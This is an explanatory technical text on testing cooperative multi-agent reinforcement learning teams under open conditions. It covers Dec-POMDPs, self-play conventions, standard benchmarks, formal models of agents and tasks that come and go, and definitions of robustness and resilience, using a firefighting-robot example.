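# Testing whether cooperative multi-agent systems withstand changing teammates, tasks and constraints

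## Cooperative agents and the benchmarks built for fixed teams

A cooperative multi-agent system is a group of artificial agents that work towards a shared goal. The agents can be warehouse robots, drones, the controllers of a power grid or programs that route network traffic. Many researchers train these teams with multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which the agents improve by trial and error, usually in a simulator. They then score the teams on benchmarks, which are standard simulated tasks for comparing training methods.

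Most of these benchmarks are closed environments, in which the team, the task and the rules stay the same between training and use. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) contrasts them with open environments, in which important factors can change. In a real warehouse, for example, a robot may break down and be replaced by one from another manufacturer, or the warehouse may start to stock something new. To test whether a team can cope with such changes, researchers usually take a benchmark made for a closed environment, change something in it and measure how far the score falls. This test is easy to run and repeat, but judging how much it proves is harder and requires knowing what the original benchmark holds fixed.

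### Reinforcement learning and return

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action that changes that state, and receives a numerical reward. The agent tries different actions without being shown the right ones, and a learning algorithm makes the choices that led to more reward more likely. Training produces a policy, a rule that assigns an action (or a probability for each possible action) to whatever the agent has observed.

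An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and its return is the total reward. Many methods discount later rewards by multiplying the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice, a reward that arrives after 100 steps counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

### The Dec-POMDP

With several agents the difficulty is that each of them sees only part of the situation. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of two robots that push a box together. Talking takes time that the robots could spend pushing, so between messages each has to decide from its own sensors alone. The standard model of such problems is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It has these elements, in the notation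 of Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*:

- $\mathbb{I}$, a finite set of $n$ agents. Here $n = 2$.
- $\mathbb{S}$, the possible states, with a probability distribution $b_0$ over starting states. A state records where the box and both robots really are.
- $\mathbb{A}_i$, the actions open to agent $i$. One action from each agent makes up a joint action $\mathbf{a}$.
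- $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$, the probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. If only one robot pushes, the box may turn instead of moving forward.
- $R(s, \mathbf{a})$, the reward, a single number for the whole team.
- $\mathbb{O}_i$, the observations that agent $i$ can receive, such as its own camera readings.
- $O(\mathbf{o} \mid \mathbf{a}, s')$, the probability that the agents receive the joint observation $\mathbf{o}$ after taking $\mathbf{a}$ and arriving in $s'$.
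- $\mathcal{H}$, the horizon (the number of steps), and $\gamma$, the discount factor. Usually one of the two is enough.

Because a single observation may not reveal the state, an agent generally does better if it remembers. Its local policy $\pi_i$ therefore maps the whole history of its own actions and observations to its next action. A joint policy $\pi$ is a set of local policies, one per agent, and the aim is to find the joint policy with the highest expected team return:

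$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\mathcal{H}-1} \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\right]$$

The search covers only joint policies that the agents can carry out separately, which makes the problem very hard. Suppose each of two robots has two actions and two possible observations. By Amato's formula, a robot that acts for four steps can have 15 different observation histories. This gives each robot $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ deterministic policies, and the two robots together have more than a billion joint policies. With a fifth step, the number of joint policies exceeds $10^{18}$. Bernstein and colleagues proved that no algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time, even with two agents, and that the worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time.

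So practitioners settle for good policies and look for them by learning. According to Amato, the most common approach is centralised training for decentralised execution. During training, agents can use one another's observations and even the true state. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own information. This works well, but it means each agent learns alongside the same teammates it will later be scored with.

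In terms of the list above, "closed" means that a joint policy is a solution for one set of agents, one transition function and one reward. If a third robot arrives or the goal changes, the team faces a different Dec-POMDP, and a policy that was optimal in the old one comes with no guarantees in the new one. A designer can partly avoid this by including the change in the state, for example with a marker for whether each robot is present, but the possible changes must then be listed beforehand.

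### Self-play and arbitrary conventions

The usual way to train a cooperative team is self-play, in which one learning process controls all the players and improves their policies together. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, write its objective for two players as maximising $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$, the expected return when the jointly trained policies play together. Self-play produced superhuman players in chess, Go and poker. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, explain that arbitrary habits do no harm in such games because all optimal policies are interchangeable, at least against an optimal opponent, when two players compete and one side's gain is the other's loss. In cooperative games, optimal policies are not all interchangeable.

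In a slightly simplified version of their example, two robots head towards each other. Each can swerve to its own left or its own right. They pass if both choose left or both choose right, and otherwise they collide.

| | Robot B: left | Robot B: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot A: left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Robot A: right** | 0 | 1 |

"Both left" and "both right" are equally good. Each is a convention, a way to coordinate that helps only if everyone follows it. A pair trained by self-play learns one of them, depending on the random numbers at the start of training, and then earns the full return of 1 every time. If we train a second pair from scratch and put one robot from each pair on the road, half the time the two pairs will have learned different conventions, so the expected return is $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0 = \tfrac{1}{2}$. More training would not help, since both pairs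 already earn the full return in self-play. The fault appears only in cross-play, where the members of a team come from separate training runs.

A second game, from Hu and colleagues, shows that self-play can also lead a team away from the safe choice. Two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers give 1 point and the tenth gives 0.9. The nine are indistinguishable, so strangers who aim for the full point match with probability 1/9 and score about 0.11 on average. If both reason that the tenth lever is the only one they can single out, they get 0.9. Pairs trained together through self-play never choose that lever, because they can always get 1. When Hu and colleagues ran the game, self-play agents got the full point in training but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs. In this game, a designer who picks the team with the best self-play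 score therefore gets one that is poorly suited to playing with strangers.

The other player's mistakes also hurt an agent more in cooperation than in competition. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, compare two small games in which an agent plans for a perfect counterpart. In the competitive game, the agent expects 3 points but gets 7 when its opponent blunders. In the cooperative game, it expects 8 points but gets 1 when its partner blunders.

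Self-play can still be a reasonable choice. If one company builds every robot on the road and ships them all with "both right", the convention is harmless. Self-play becomes a problem when people treat its score as a measure of the ability to cooperate in general. It remains widely used, as *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) points out.

### Five benchmark worlds

In Level-Based Foraging, agents walk around a square grid and collect food. Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) released the version described here in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*. Every agent and every item of food has a level, and a group of agents next to an item can load it if their levels add up to at least the item's level. An agent of level 1 and one of level 2 can together load an item of level 3 that neither could load alone. Each agent can move in four directions,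 load food or stand still. Depending on the task, it sees the whole grid or only the squares within two steps. The rewards are scaled so that a team that collects everything earns a total of 1. The food's location changes with each episode, but each task has a fixed grid size, number of agents and number of items, which its name gives. For example, "15x15-4p-5f" has four players and five items on a 15-by-15 grid. The policy's input also assumes a fixed team, because it lists three numbers for each item and three for each agent. Three items and two agents take 15 numbers, and a third agent would add three more. Researchers still use the game in this form. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has one task with two agents and two items and another with six agents and four items.

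Carroll and colleagues built Overcooked, a simplified copy of the video game of the same name, because existing environments did not make coordination difficult enough. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and serve it. Each delivery earns the team 20 points, and the score is the total reward over 400 steps. A cook can move in four directions, wait or "interact", which does whatever the tile in front of the cook allows. Both cooks see the whole kitchen, though a redesign, Overcooked V2, hides part of it. The recipe and the number of cooks never change, and the kitchen stays the same within a task. Each of the five layouts has its own difficulty. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, the cooks do better by passing onions across the counter than by walking around it. Self-play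 agents did extremely well when paired with themselves, but when paired with a model of human play, they struggled to match an agent that imitated people. The pattern was the same but weaker with real people. The five layouts were still in use in November 2026, when *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reported results on them for cross-play and for play with stand-ins for humans.

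Hanabi is a card game for two to five players who can see everyone's cards except their own. The 50 cards come in five colours with ranks from 1 to 5, and the team tries to build one stack per colour in ascending order. On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint points out all of a teammate's cards of one colour or one rank, and uses one of eight shared tokens. Discarding a card or completing a stack returns a token. Each card on a stack is worth a point, for a maximum of 25, but a team that makes three wrong plays scores zero. The deck, the rules and the number of players are fixed, and only the deal varies. There are too few tokens to give full information, so good players rely on conventions that give hints extra meaning. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) found that one trained agent used colour hints to mean that the partner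 could probably discard the fourth card, while another used different colours to indicate which card to play. In the two-player game, their agents scored 20 or more when paired with themselves but far less in mixed pairs, where some scored nearly zero. Part of the drop is due to the scoring rule, since three misread hints can reduce a high score to zero. Rainbow, one of the algorithms they tested, learned nearly the same strategy in every run, so separate training does not always produce different conventions.

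The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) uses small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II and gives each unit on one side its own agent. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) describes 14 scenarios. In one of them, "corridor", six units have to block a narrow passage against 24 attackers. An agent sees the position, health and type of units within a radius of 9 but can shoot only within a radius of 6, so it has to move closer before it can fire. It cannot tell a distant teammate from a dead one. It can move in four directions, stop, or attack a particular enemy (medical units heal instead). During training the team earns reward for damage, kills and victory, and the published score is the percentage of battles won. Each scenario fixes the map, both armies and the time limit, and the game's own scripted program always controls the enemy. To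 keep results comparable, Samvelyan and colleagues tell researchers not to change the maps, the observations, the actions or the difficulty of the enemy. *SMACv2* (2022) later revised the benchmark.

The Multi-Particle Environments, the simplest of the five, consist of discs that move on a flat surface with a few landmarks. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) describes the two tasks that matter most for cooperation. In cooperative navigation, also called Spread, the agents must cover all the landmarks. They see the relative positions of everything, and the team loses points for collisions and for the distance from each landmark to the nearest agent. In the speaker-listener task, the speaker knows which of three landmarks is the goal but cannot move, and the listener can move but does not know the goal. The speaker sends a signal at each step, and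 the reward depends on how close the listener gets to the goal. Several older learning methods failed at this task, with the listener learning to ignore the signals and stay in the middle of the landmarks. In the version that Papoudakis and colleagues use, Spread has three agents and three landmarks, and every episode lasts 25 steps. Starting positions vary, but the number of agents, their roles and how the reward is calculated stay fixed.

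### From a fixed world to a changing one

All five worlds involve chance, but it is the same kind of chance the team has met throughout training. In Hanabi, for example, every new deal comes from the same deck. Openness instead means that agents come and go, tasks change, or the agents' own abilities and goals change. Researchers have modified each of these worlds to add some form of openness. *Fluid-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, adapts Level-Based Foraging so that agents can bring new agents into the game. Each agent's observation then includes a marker for every possible teammate, alive or not, and the maximum population size. The team size varies, but only within limits the designer set before training.

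A good score in such a game does not show whether a team has learned to work with a changing group or has only learned one more closed environment with a slightly longer list of situations. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) argues that even on unaltered benchmarks a high return can come from a shortcut. It is therefore unclear how much a good score on a changed version of a benchmark shows about a system whose surroundings keep changing.

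## What can change in an open system

In one example, three robots fight forest fires. Each robot carries a tank of suppressant, such as water or chemicals, and leaves to refill when the tank is empty. Lightning starts new fires, while old ones spread or go out. Over the years, wear reduces how much each tank can hold. *Individual Planning in Open and Typed Agent Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Eck and colleagues, 2016) used a similar example to study planning when agents come and go, and it has since become standard in the field.

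### Agents, tasks and frames

Eck, Soh and Doshi (2023), in *Decision making in open agent systems*, distinguish three forms of openness. The firefighting crew has all of them:

- **Agent openness:** agents join or leave the system. A robot drives off to refill, breaks down for good or arrives from another crew.
- **Task openness:** tasks appear, disappear or change. A fire ignites or goes out.
- **Frame openness:** the abilities, goals or preferences of an agent change while it remains in the system. A robot's tank shrinks to half its size.

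Eck, Soh and Doshi themselves call the last form "type openness". The word "frame" comes from planning research. *Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems* (Eck, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses it for an agent's capabilities and preferences. "Frame" avoids confusion with research on teamwork with strangers, where "type" means a teammate's unknown way of behaving.

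As a firefighting robot sprays, the level in its tank falls, which is an ordinary change of state that any Dec-POMDP can describe. When the robot leaves to refill, the crew has agent openness. Frame openness occurs only when the tank's capacity changes. Patino, Billings and colleagues (2026) used the term this way in *Second MOASEI Competition at AAMAS'2026*, when they added changing tank capacities and firefighting ranges to a wildfire contest. If the crew instead replaces a robot with one that has a smaller tank, the crew's abilities change in the same way, but through agent openness.

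*Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems* (Saleh Abadi and Soh, 2025) uses a looser definition of task openness, which includes a fire growing or shrinking as well as new fires appearing. By that definition almost every benchmark is task-open, since the state of a task nearly always changes as agents work on it. More usefully, the paper distinguishes turnover, where an agent or task comes or goes for good, from absence, where it later returns. A robot that returns from refilling still has its old habits and a memory of the fire before it left, while a replacement may have neither.

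Earlier work defined openness differently. According to Chandrasekaran and colleagues, Shehory defined it in 2001 as the ability to add agents beyond those a system started with. *Modularity and Openness in Modeling Multi-Agent Systems* (Jamroga and colleagues, 2013) made this a matter of degree. By its definition, a system is more open the less one has to redesign the rest of it when an agent joins or leaves. Its example is a server that sends personalised information and has to add each new client to its distribution lists. Other work from the same period measured openness by the rate at which agents and tasks come and go. These measures can disagree. A crew that could take on a fourth robot without any reprogramming is very open by Jamroga's standard, but closed by the rate of arrivals if no fourth robot ever arrives. Openness in the older sense is a merit of the software rather than,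 as in the newer sense, a difficulty it has to cope with.

### Timing, causes and foreknowledge

Systems with the same form of openness can pose very different problems depending, for example, on whether the change comes between episodes or within them. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, call a system open if agents may enter and leave at any time during the interaction, without necessarily notifying the others. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, call a system open if the designer controls only some of the agents. Their framework draws a team at random when an episode begins, partly from agents the designer trains and partly from agents the designer does not control.

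Each definition includes some systems that the other excludes. Three robots that trained together and leave in turn to refill form an open system under Albrecht and Stone's definition, but not under Wang and colleagues', which requires an uncontrolled agent. A crew with one unfamiliar robot that stays from start to finish is open under Wang and colleagues' definition but closed under Albrecht and Stone's.

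If a change happens within an episode, an agent has to notice it while still working. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe how an agent can do this without communication. Two robots are fighting a large fire when one leaves unseen. The other expects the fire to keep shrinking, but it stays the same size. That would be unlikely if both were still spraying, so the remaining robot assigns a higher probability to its partner having left. After several more such observations, it is confident enough to move to a fire where another robot can help. It therefore responds late, and with two or more partners it may be unable to tell which one has gone.

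Open systems also differ in whether the agents' own behaviour affects who joins or leaves. *Submodular Policy Learning for Distributed Task Allocation in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Liu, Ballotta and colleagues, 2026) assumes that arrivals and departures do not depend on the agents' policies or on how the state changes. This assumption fits random hardware faults better than battery recharging, which the paper also lists as a reason for leaving, because a robot that works harder drains its battery sooner. In the wildfire task in *TANDEM* (Saleh Abadi, Eck and Soh, 2026), a robot leaves exactly when its suppressant runs out, so its earlier choices determine when it leaves. In *Power Indices for Team Reformation Planning Under Uncertainty* (Cohen and Mouaddib, 2019), the planner controls the team directly by selecting which members of a fixed population will act at every step.

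A crew of robots can only prepare for random departures, but it can also schedule departures that the robots themselves cause. Suppose two robots each start with enough suppressant for five sprays. If both spray at every step, both leave to refill after five steps and the fire burns unattended. A better policy sends one of them to refill early.

The remaining difference is whether anyone knows the possible changes beforehand. Chandrasekaran and colleagues let robots leave and return but exclude newcomers, so every possible crew is known before the first fire. Eck and colleagues also exclude newcomers. With a list of the possible crews, a designer can write the changes into the state, and the formal models show how much openness that removes.

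### Models with changing sets

Cohen, Dibangoye and Mouaddib relaxed the Dec-POMDP's fixed set of agents in 2017 with the Open Dec-POMDP. As Saleh Abadi, Eck and Soh restate it in *TANDEM*, the fixed team becomes a population $\mathcal{N}$ from which a smaller group, the coalition $C$, is active at any step. Only active agents act and observe. A single function describes how everything changes:

$$\phi(s', \mathbf{o}', C' \mid \mathbf{a}, s, C)$$

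$\phi$ gives the probability that the next state is $s'$, the agents observe $\mathbf{o}'$ and the next coalition is $C'$, given the current state $s$, the coalition $C$ and its joint action $\mathbf{a}$. For the firefighting crew, $\mathcal{N} = \{1, 2, 3\}$. While robot 2 refills, $C = \{1, 3\}$, and $\phi$ includes the chance that robot 2 comes back at the next step. The starting distribution covers coalitions as well as states, and the reward depends on the actions of only the active agents.

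*TANDEM* extends this model to let tasks appear and disappear. It splits the state into two parts, $s_t = (x_t, K_t)$, where $K_t$ is the set of fires burning at time $t$, drawn from a fixed set $\mathcal{K}$ of possible fires, and $x_t$ is the rest of the state. A robot's available actions depend on the state because it can spray a fire only while that fire exists. It can always do nothing, so it always has at least one available action.

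Other models build on stochastic games, also called Markov games, in which each agent can have its own reward. Patino and colleagues describe their contests as partially observable stochastic games, where each agent also sees only part of the state. Saleh Abadi, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *PLATO*, define a game whose agents and tasks can both vary. They write $N^t$ for the current agents and $X^t$ for the current tasks, and use a generator $\Psi$ to build the game for each moment from a base game $M$:

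$$M^t = \Psi(M, X^t, N^t)$$

When a fire breaks out, the generator adds "suppress this fire" to every robot's actions and updates the states, transitions and rewards to match. When a robot leaves, the generator removes that robot's part of the state and its reward. The sets have no maximum size, whereas in the Open Dec-POMDP the population limits their size from the start.

### Rewriting an open system as a closed one

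When there is such a limit, an Open Dec-POMDP can become an ordinary Dec-POMDP. Make every member of the population a permanent agent, and let the new state be the pair $(s, C)$, so that it records who is present. Give each agent one extra observation, "absent", for the steps on which it is away, and ignore whatever action it chooses on those steps. If $\mathbf{a}_C$ stands for the actions of the agents who are present, the new transition function and reward are

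$$\bar{T}\big((s,C), \mathbf{a}, (s',C')\big) = \sum_{\mathbf{o}'} \phi(s', \mathbf{o}', C' \mid \mathbf{a}_C, s, C), \qquad \bar{R}\big((s,C), \mathbf{a}\big) = r(s, \mathbf{a}_C).$$

In the closed version, the set of agents, the transition function and the reward are all fixed. Any policy for the open system has a counterpart in the closed version that earns the same return. The closed version also allows slightly more, because an agent can count its "absent" observations and work out how long it was gone, whereas in *TANDEM* an agent's memory pauses while it is away.

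The same method removes the other forms of openness. Suppose fires can break out at four known places and each tank is either full-sized or half-sized. Three robots can be present or absent in $2^3 = 8$ combinations, the four places can burn or not in $2^4 = 16$, and the tanks can have $2^3 = 8$ combinations of sizes, for a total of 1,024 cases. A state that records which case applies covers every change in the example. *TANDEM* already treats fires this way, since its set of possible fires is fixed and the state records which are burning.

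Designers have long put agents that die into an "absorbing state". As *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cohen, Teng and colleagues, 2021) describes, the agent then stays in that state, whatever it does, until the episode ends. SMAC, the StarCraft benchmark, handles dead units this way. Its agents leave during an episode, which meets the definition of agent openness, yet SMAC is a standard example of a closed environment, so the definition alone is evidently not enough to determine which benchmarks count as open.

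The rewriting helps with learning. A robot might save a forest by blocking a fire but be destroyed in the process. Without an absorbing state, its experience ends before the reward arrives, so it cannot learn that the sacrifice was worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues call this the posthumous credit assignment problem. An absorbing state lets the learning algorithm pass the value of the later reward back to the robot.

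But the larger model can be much harder to solve. Eck and colleagues calculate that tracking whether each of 40 neighbours is present multiplies the number of states by $2^{40}$, or about 1.1 trillion. They reduce this by keeping each presence marker inside a separate model of that neighbour, so that the problem grows in proportion to the number of neighbours. They then have the agent model only a sample of its neighbours and extrapolate to the rest, as opinion polls do. With 50 neighbours of the same kind, a sample of 34 is enough to estimate the share that will choose each action to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. A sample of 18 is enough to estimate it to within 20 points.

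Placeholders can also make learning harder. Cohen and colleagues trained neural networks to compute the average of up to ten numbers, with a placeholder for each missing number. A standard fully connected network needed more training when more placeholders could occur. A network with attention, which can process only the numbers actually present, learned faster and coped better with variation. The task is far simpler than firefighting, but it isolates the problem because both networks were learning the same function and differed only in how they represented absence. Placeholders also require a maximum number of agents. When agents can create further agents, that maximum may be unknown, so the designer has to pick an arbitrarily large number.

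### What then remains of openness

If a list of possible changes is enough to make a system closed, perhaps an open system is one without such a list. This is plausible, but the definition needs to specify who lacks the list.

The designer may know everything that can change in a system even when the learner does not. In the *TANDEM* wildfire task, the probability that an empty tank refills varies from episode to episode, and the robots never observe it. In the work of Chandrasekaran and colleagues, a robot does not know how fast its neighbour uses up suppressant, so it starts with a probability distribution over the possible rates and updates it as the neighbour comes and goes. In both cases the designer can include the unknown quantity in the state as a hidden variable. Dec-POMDPs already handle such variables, so partial observability covers the learner's ignorance.

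A model may leave out changes that its designer didn't foresee. For example, the fire service might buy a robot that drops foam, which nobody considered when building the model. The model's state has no marker for this robot, and its list of actions has no entry for dropping foam. Once the robot arrives, a designer can write a larger model that includes it, and with hindsight this works for any sequence of surprises. A system is therefore open relative to a particular model at a particular time.

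*PLATO* is a useful test of this view because it sets no limit on the number of fires or robots, so no finite list of presence markers can cover them all. Still, the generator has to determine how each new fire affects the game, and the policy receives every fire as a row of the same features with one action attached. Any number of fires can be represented this way, but a flood would not fit the format if handling it required information missing from the features or a choice between several actions. The designer can therefore know exactly what kinds of things will appear without knowing how many.

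Defining openness as ignorance makes it depend on the observer, so two designers can classify the same crew differently. That seems acceptable for a theory of testing, since every test is of a particular training process. A more serious objection is that a designer can be ignorant of something that doesn't change. If nobody knows how quickly pine burns, the designer is missing a fact, but the system may still be constant.

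The other objection is that known changes can be hard too. Saleh Abadi and Soh trained two common algorithms on a small wildfire grid, using padding (placeholder values that keep the input the same size) and disabling unavailable actions. They report less stable learning and worse performance under openness, even though they acknowledge that padding captures only bounded openness. Raw returns can be misleading here. In *TANDEM*, the same method earned 48.0 in a closed wildfire task and 290.1 in an open one, presumably because new fires bring new chances to score. Still, the results on learning and the $2^{40}$ extra combinations together suggest that bounded openness is more than bookkeeping.

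Openness requires a change in the agents or tasks. Whether the people who trained the team could have listed that change is a separate question. Suppose one crew of robots trains in groups of two to five and another only in groups of three, and both then take the same test, fighting a fire in a group of four. Only the second crew faces a group size that its training left out, and the score alone doesn't show this difference. Both crews also differ from one in an open-ended scenario, where even the tester has no complete list of possible changes.

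### Changes that the three forms leave out

The scheme of Eck, Soh and Doshi covers what happens to agents and tasks. The elements of a Dec-POMDP suggest further things that can change, and some of them have no place in it:

| What changes | Example | Form of openness |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | A robot leaves to refill | Agent |
| Actions | A robot loses its hose | Frame |
| Reward | Houses now matter more than trees | Task or frame |
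| Transitions | Stronger wind spreads fire faster | None |
| Observations | Smoke blocks every camera | None |
| Horizon | The crew has less time | None |
| Rules or costs | The crew must use less water | None |

The last row is missing even from the Dec-POMDP, which has a reward but no separate limits. To add one, let $c(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$ be the amount of water the crew uses at step $t$, and require that

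$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\mathcal{H}-1} c(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\right] \le d,$$

where $d$ is the water budget. Suppose $d$ falls from 100 units to 60. The robots, the fires and the tanks are all the same as before, but the old policy may now be forbidden. One could try to call this frame openness and give each of the three robots a limit of 20. That is a different problem, however. Under the shared budget, a robot next to the worst fire could use 50 units while the others used 5 each, and individual limits would rule this out.

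Changes in habit are also hard to classify. Suppose a robot that always passed others on the left starts to pass on the right. Its abilities and goals are the same, so this is not frame openness if a frame consists of capabilities and preferences. Saleh Abadi and Soh also include changes in behaviour, which would cover it. The change could affect a partner that relies on the old convention more than a smaller tank would.

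A broader scheme comes from general machine learning. In "Open-environment machine learning" (2022), Zhi-Hua Zhou contrasts the usual closed setting, where the important factors in learning stay constant, with one where they can change. Yuan and colleagues, who apply the idea to cooperative agents, list four kinds of change that this research studies: new categories, changing features (the inputs to a learning system), changing data distributions (how often different inputs occur) and changing objectives.

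Several of the missing cases fit this list. Stronger wind changes the distribution of what the robots encounter, and a water budget can count as a change in the objective. The list also groups some changes differently. In Level-Based Foraging, adding a teammate lengthens the policy's input, so it counts as a change of features as well as agent openness. This classification is helpful because it identifies the first point of failure, which is that a network with a fixed-size input has no room for the added teammate.

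But Zhou's categories were made for a single learner and its data, and they have no separate place for teammates who adapt. A new teammate may be trying to guess the crew's conventions while the crew tries to guess the teammate's, whereas wind that spreads a fire faster does not respond to what the robots do. Treating both as a change in the data leaves out this mutual adaptation, which is specific to cooperation. The three forms of openness cover changes in agents but omit changes in rules and physics, so a tester who wants to cover all of these needs both schemes.

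## Robustness and resilience, and tests that add noise or faults

The oldest way to alter a benchmark is to keep the agents and their task but disturb something else. A tester might blur the agents' cameras, garble some of their actions or strengthen the wind. Researchers call a team that copes well with this robust, resilient, general or adaptable. Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025) complain in their review of the field, *Adaptability in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, that authors define many such terms inconsistently. These differences in meaning matter because a team can do well in one sense and badly in another.

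### Four ways to cope with change

Imagine two firefighting crews that each earn 10 points a minute in clear air. Smoke blinds their cameras for ten minutes and then clears.

Crew A keeps driving its usual routes from memory, so it still reaches most of the fires. But small steering errors add up, and when the smoke clears the robots are in a valley where no training episode began. They wander and put out very little. Crew B stops when it can't see and sprays only what is within reach. When the smoke clears, it continues from where it stopped.

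| | Points during the smoke | Points in the ten minutes after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoke | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Crew A | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| Crew B | 20 | 90 | 110 |

Robustness is how much performance a fixed policy keeps during a disturbance, and resilience is how well the policy recovers afterward. A team that is robust but not resilient can earn the same total return over an episode as one that is resilient but not robust, so a tester who looks only at that total can't tell them apart.

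Generalisation is how well a fixed policy performs in situations that differ from those in its training. It overlaps with both robustness and resilience. Crew A's 90 points show robustness, but they also show generalisation only if the crew never trained in smoke.

Adaptation is a change in behaviour in response to new conditions. An agent can adapt by remembering recent events and acting on them, or through further training that changes its policy. If the smoke never clears, and a third crew earns 2 points in the first minute but 8 in the tenth because it has worked out how to steer by heat, that crew has adapted. Crew A did well in the smoke without adapting.

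The review by Hu and colleagues uses "adaptability" for three different things. Learning adaptability is whether a training method still works when researchers apply it from scratch to a new case, such as a larger team. Policy adaptability is whether a trained policy works with new tasks or partners without retraining, which is generalisation in the sense used above. Scenario-driven adaptability is whether test environments are varied enough, so it describes the benchmark more than the agents.

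The review also grades nine families of methods on learning adaptability. Only independent learning, in which each agent learns alone from its own observations, gets full marks in all seven columns. However, the review notes that these methods often coordinate poorly when agents depend closely on one another. The grades therefore show where a method can be applied, not how good the resulting team will be.

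Control engineers have distinguished robustness from resilience for longer. *Resilient Control* (2020) describes robust systems as "hard to break" and resilient ones as "easy to fix". *Multi-Agent Learning for Resilient Distributed Control Systems* (2022) recommends robust design for frequent, foreseeable events, such as changes in electrical load, and resilient mechanisms for rare events that would cost too much to withstand. This distinction depends on which events a designer prepares for, whereas with the two crews it depends only on timing, and the same patch of smoke tests both properties.

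### The two formulas

Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define the two properties by timing. Let $u$ be a disturbance drawn from a set $\mathcal{U}$, $\pi$ the team's fixed policy and $s_0$ a state in which episodes normally start. Write $V^{\pi}(s)$ for the discounted return that the team can expect from state $s$ without any disturbance, and $V^{\pi}_{u}(s)$ for the same return while $u$ acts. In this shorter notation, robustness is

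$$J^{\text{robust}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u,\,s_0}\big[V^{\pi}_{u}(s_0)\big]$$

and resilience is

$$J^{\text{resilience}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u,\,s_u}\big[V^{\pi}(s_u)\big].$$

For robustness, the disturbance acts throughout the episode, which is why $V$ has the subscript $u$. For resilience, a new episode begins in a state $s_u$ that the disturbance caused, and the team faces no further disturbance. With ten-minute episodes and no discounting, crew A has a robustness of 90 and a resilience of 20.

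Both formulas give a return, not the share of the return that the team keeps. A team that earns 200 points in clear air and 100 in smoke therefore counts as more robust than one that earns 80 in both, even though smoke halves the first team's points.

The resilience score can also partly reflect robustness, because each team starts its recovery from wherever the disturbance left it. A disturbance may barely affect a robust team, which then scores high partly because it had little to recover from. Starting every team from the same set of disturbed states would avoid this.

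Li and colleagues found both of the crews' patterns in simulated drones. In one task, two drones had to fly to separate goals while an attack slightly altered what they observed. They reached roughly the right area but kept drifting off their goals. Once the attack stopped, they flew there normally, so they were resilient but not robust. In another task, two drones shared a goal and the disturbance added more and larger obstacles. They reached the goal with only minor collisions, but when a new episode began from where the disturbance had left them, close to the goal, they accelerated too hard, overshot and struggled to settle. They were robust but not resilient, because they had always started farther away and didn't generalise to the new starting position. (The paper's appendix seems to have swapped the headings of these two cases.)

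Some researchers use "resilience" more broadly. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) defines cooperative resilience to include absorbing a disruption as well as recovering from it, so the term also covers what Li and colleagues call robustness. *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (2024) compares a team's performance over time with a reference curve, and *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) uses this approach to compare humans with language models. A score of 1 means that the disruption made no difference. A harmonic mean combines the scores for several measures of collective welfare. With scores of 1 and 0.25, the harmonic mean is 0.4 while the ordinary average is 0.625, so a high score on one measure cannot easily make up for a low score on another. A single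 score that covers both robustness and recovery could hide the difference between crews A and B.

### Averages and worst cases

The formulas of Li and colleagues average over disturbances. Much of the research on robust learning instead asks for the best result in the worst case. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, a library and benchmark for single agents, write this objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \inf_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J(\pi; P, r_0),$$

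where $\mathcal{P}$ is a set of possible transition functions and $r_0$ is the undisturbed reward. The symbol $\inf$ stands for the lowest return that any transition function in the set can produce (or the limit it approaches).

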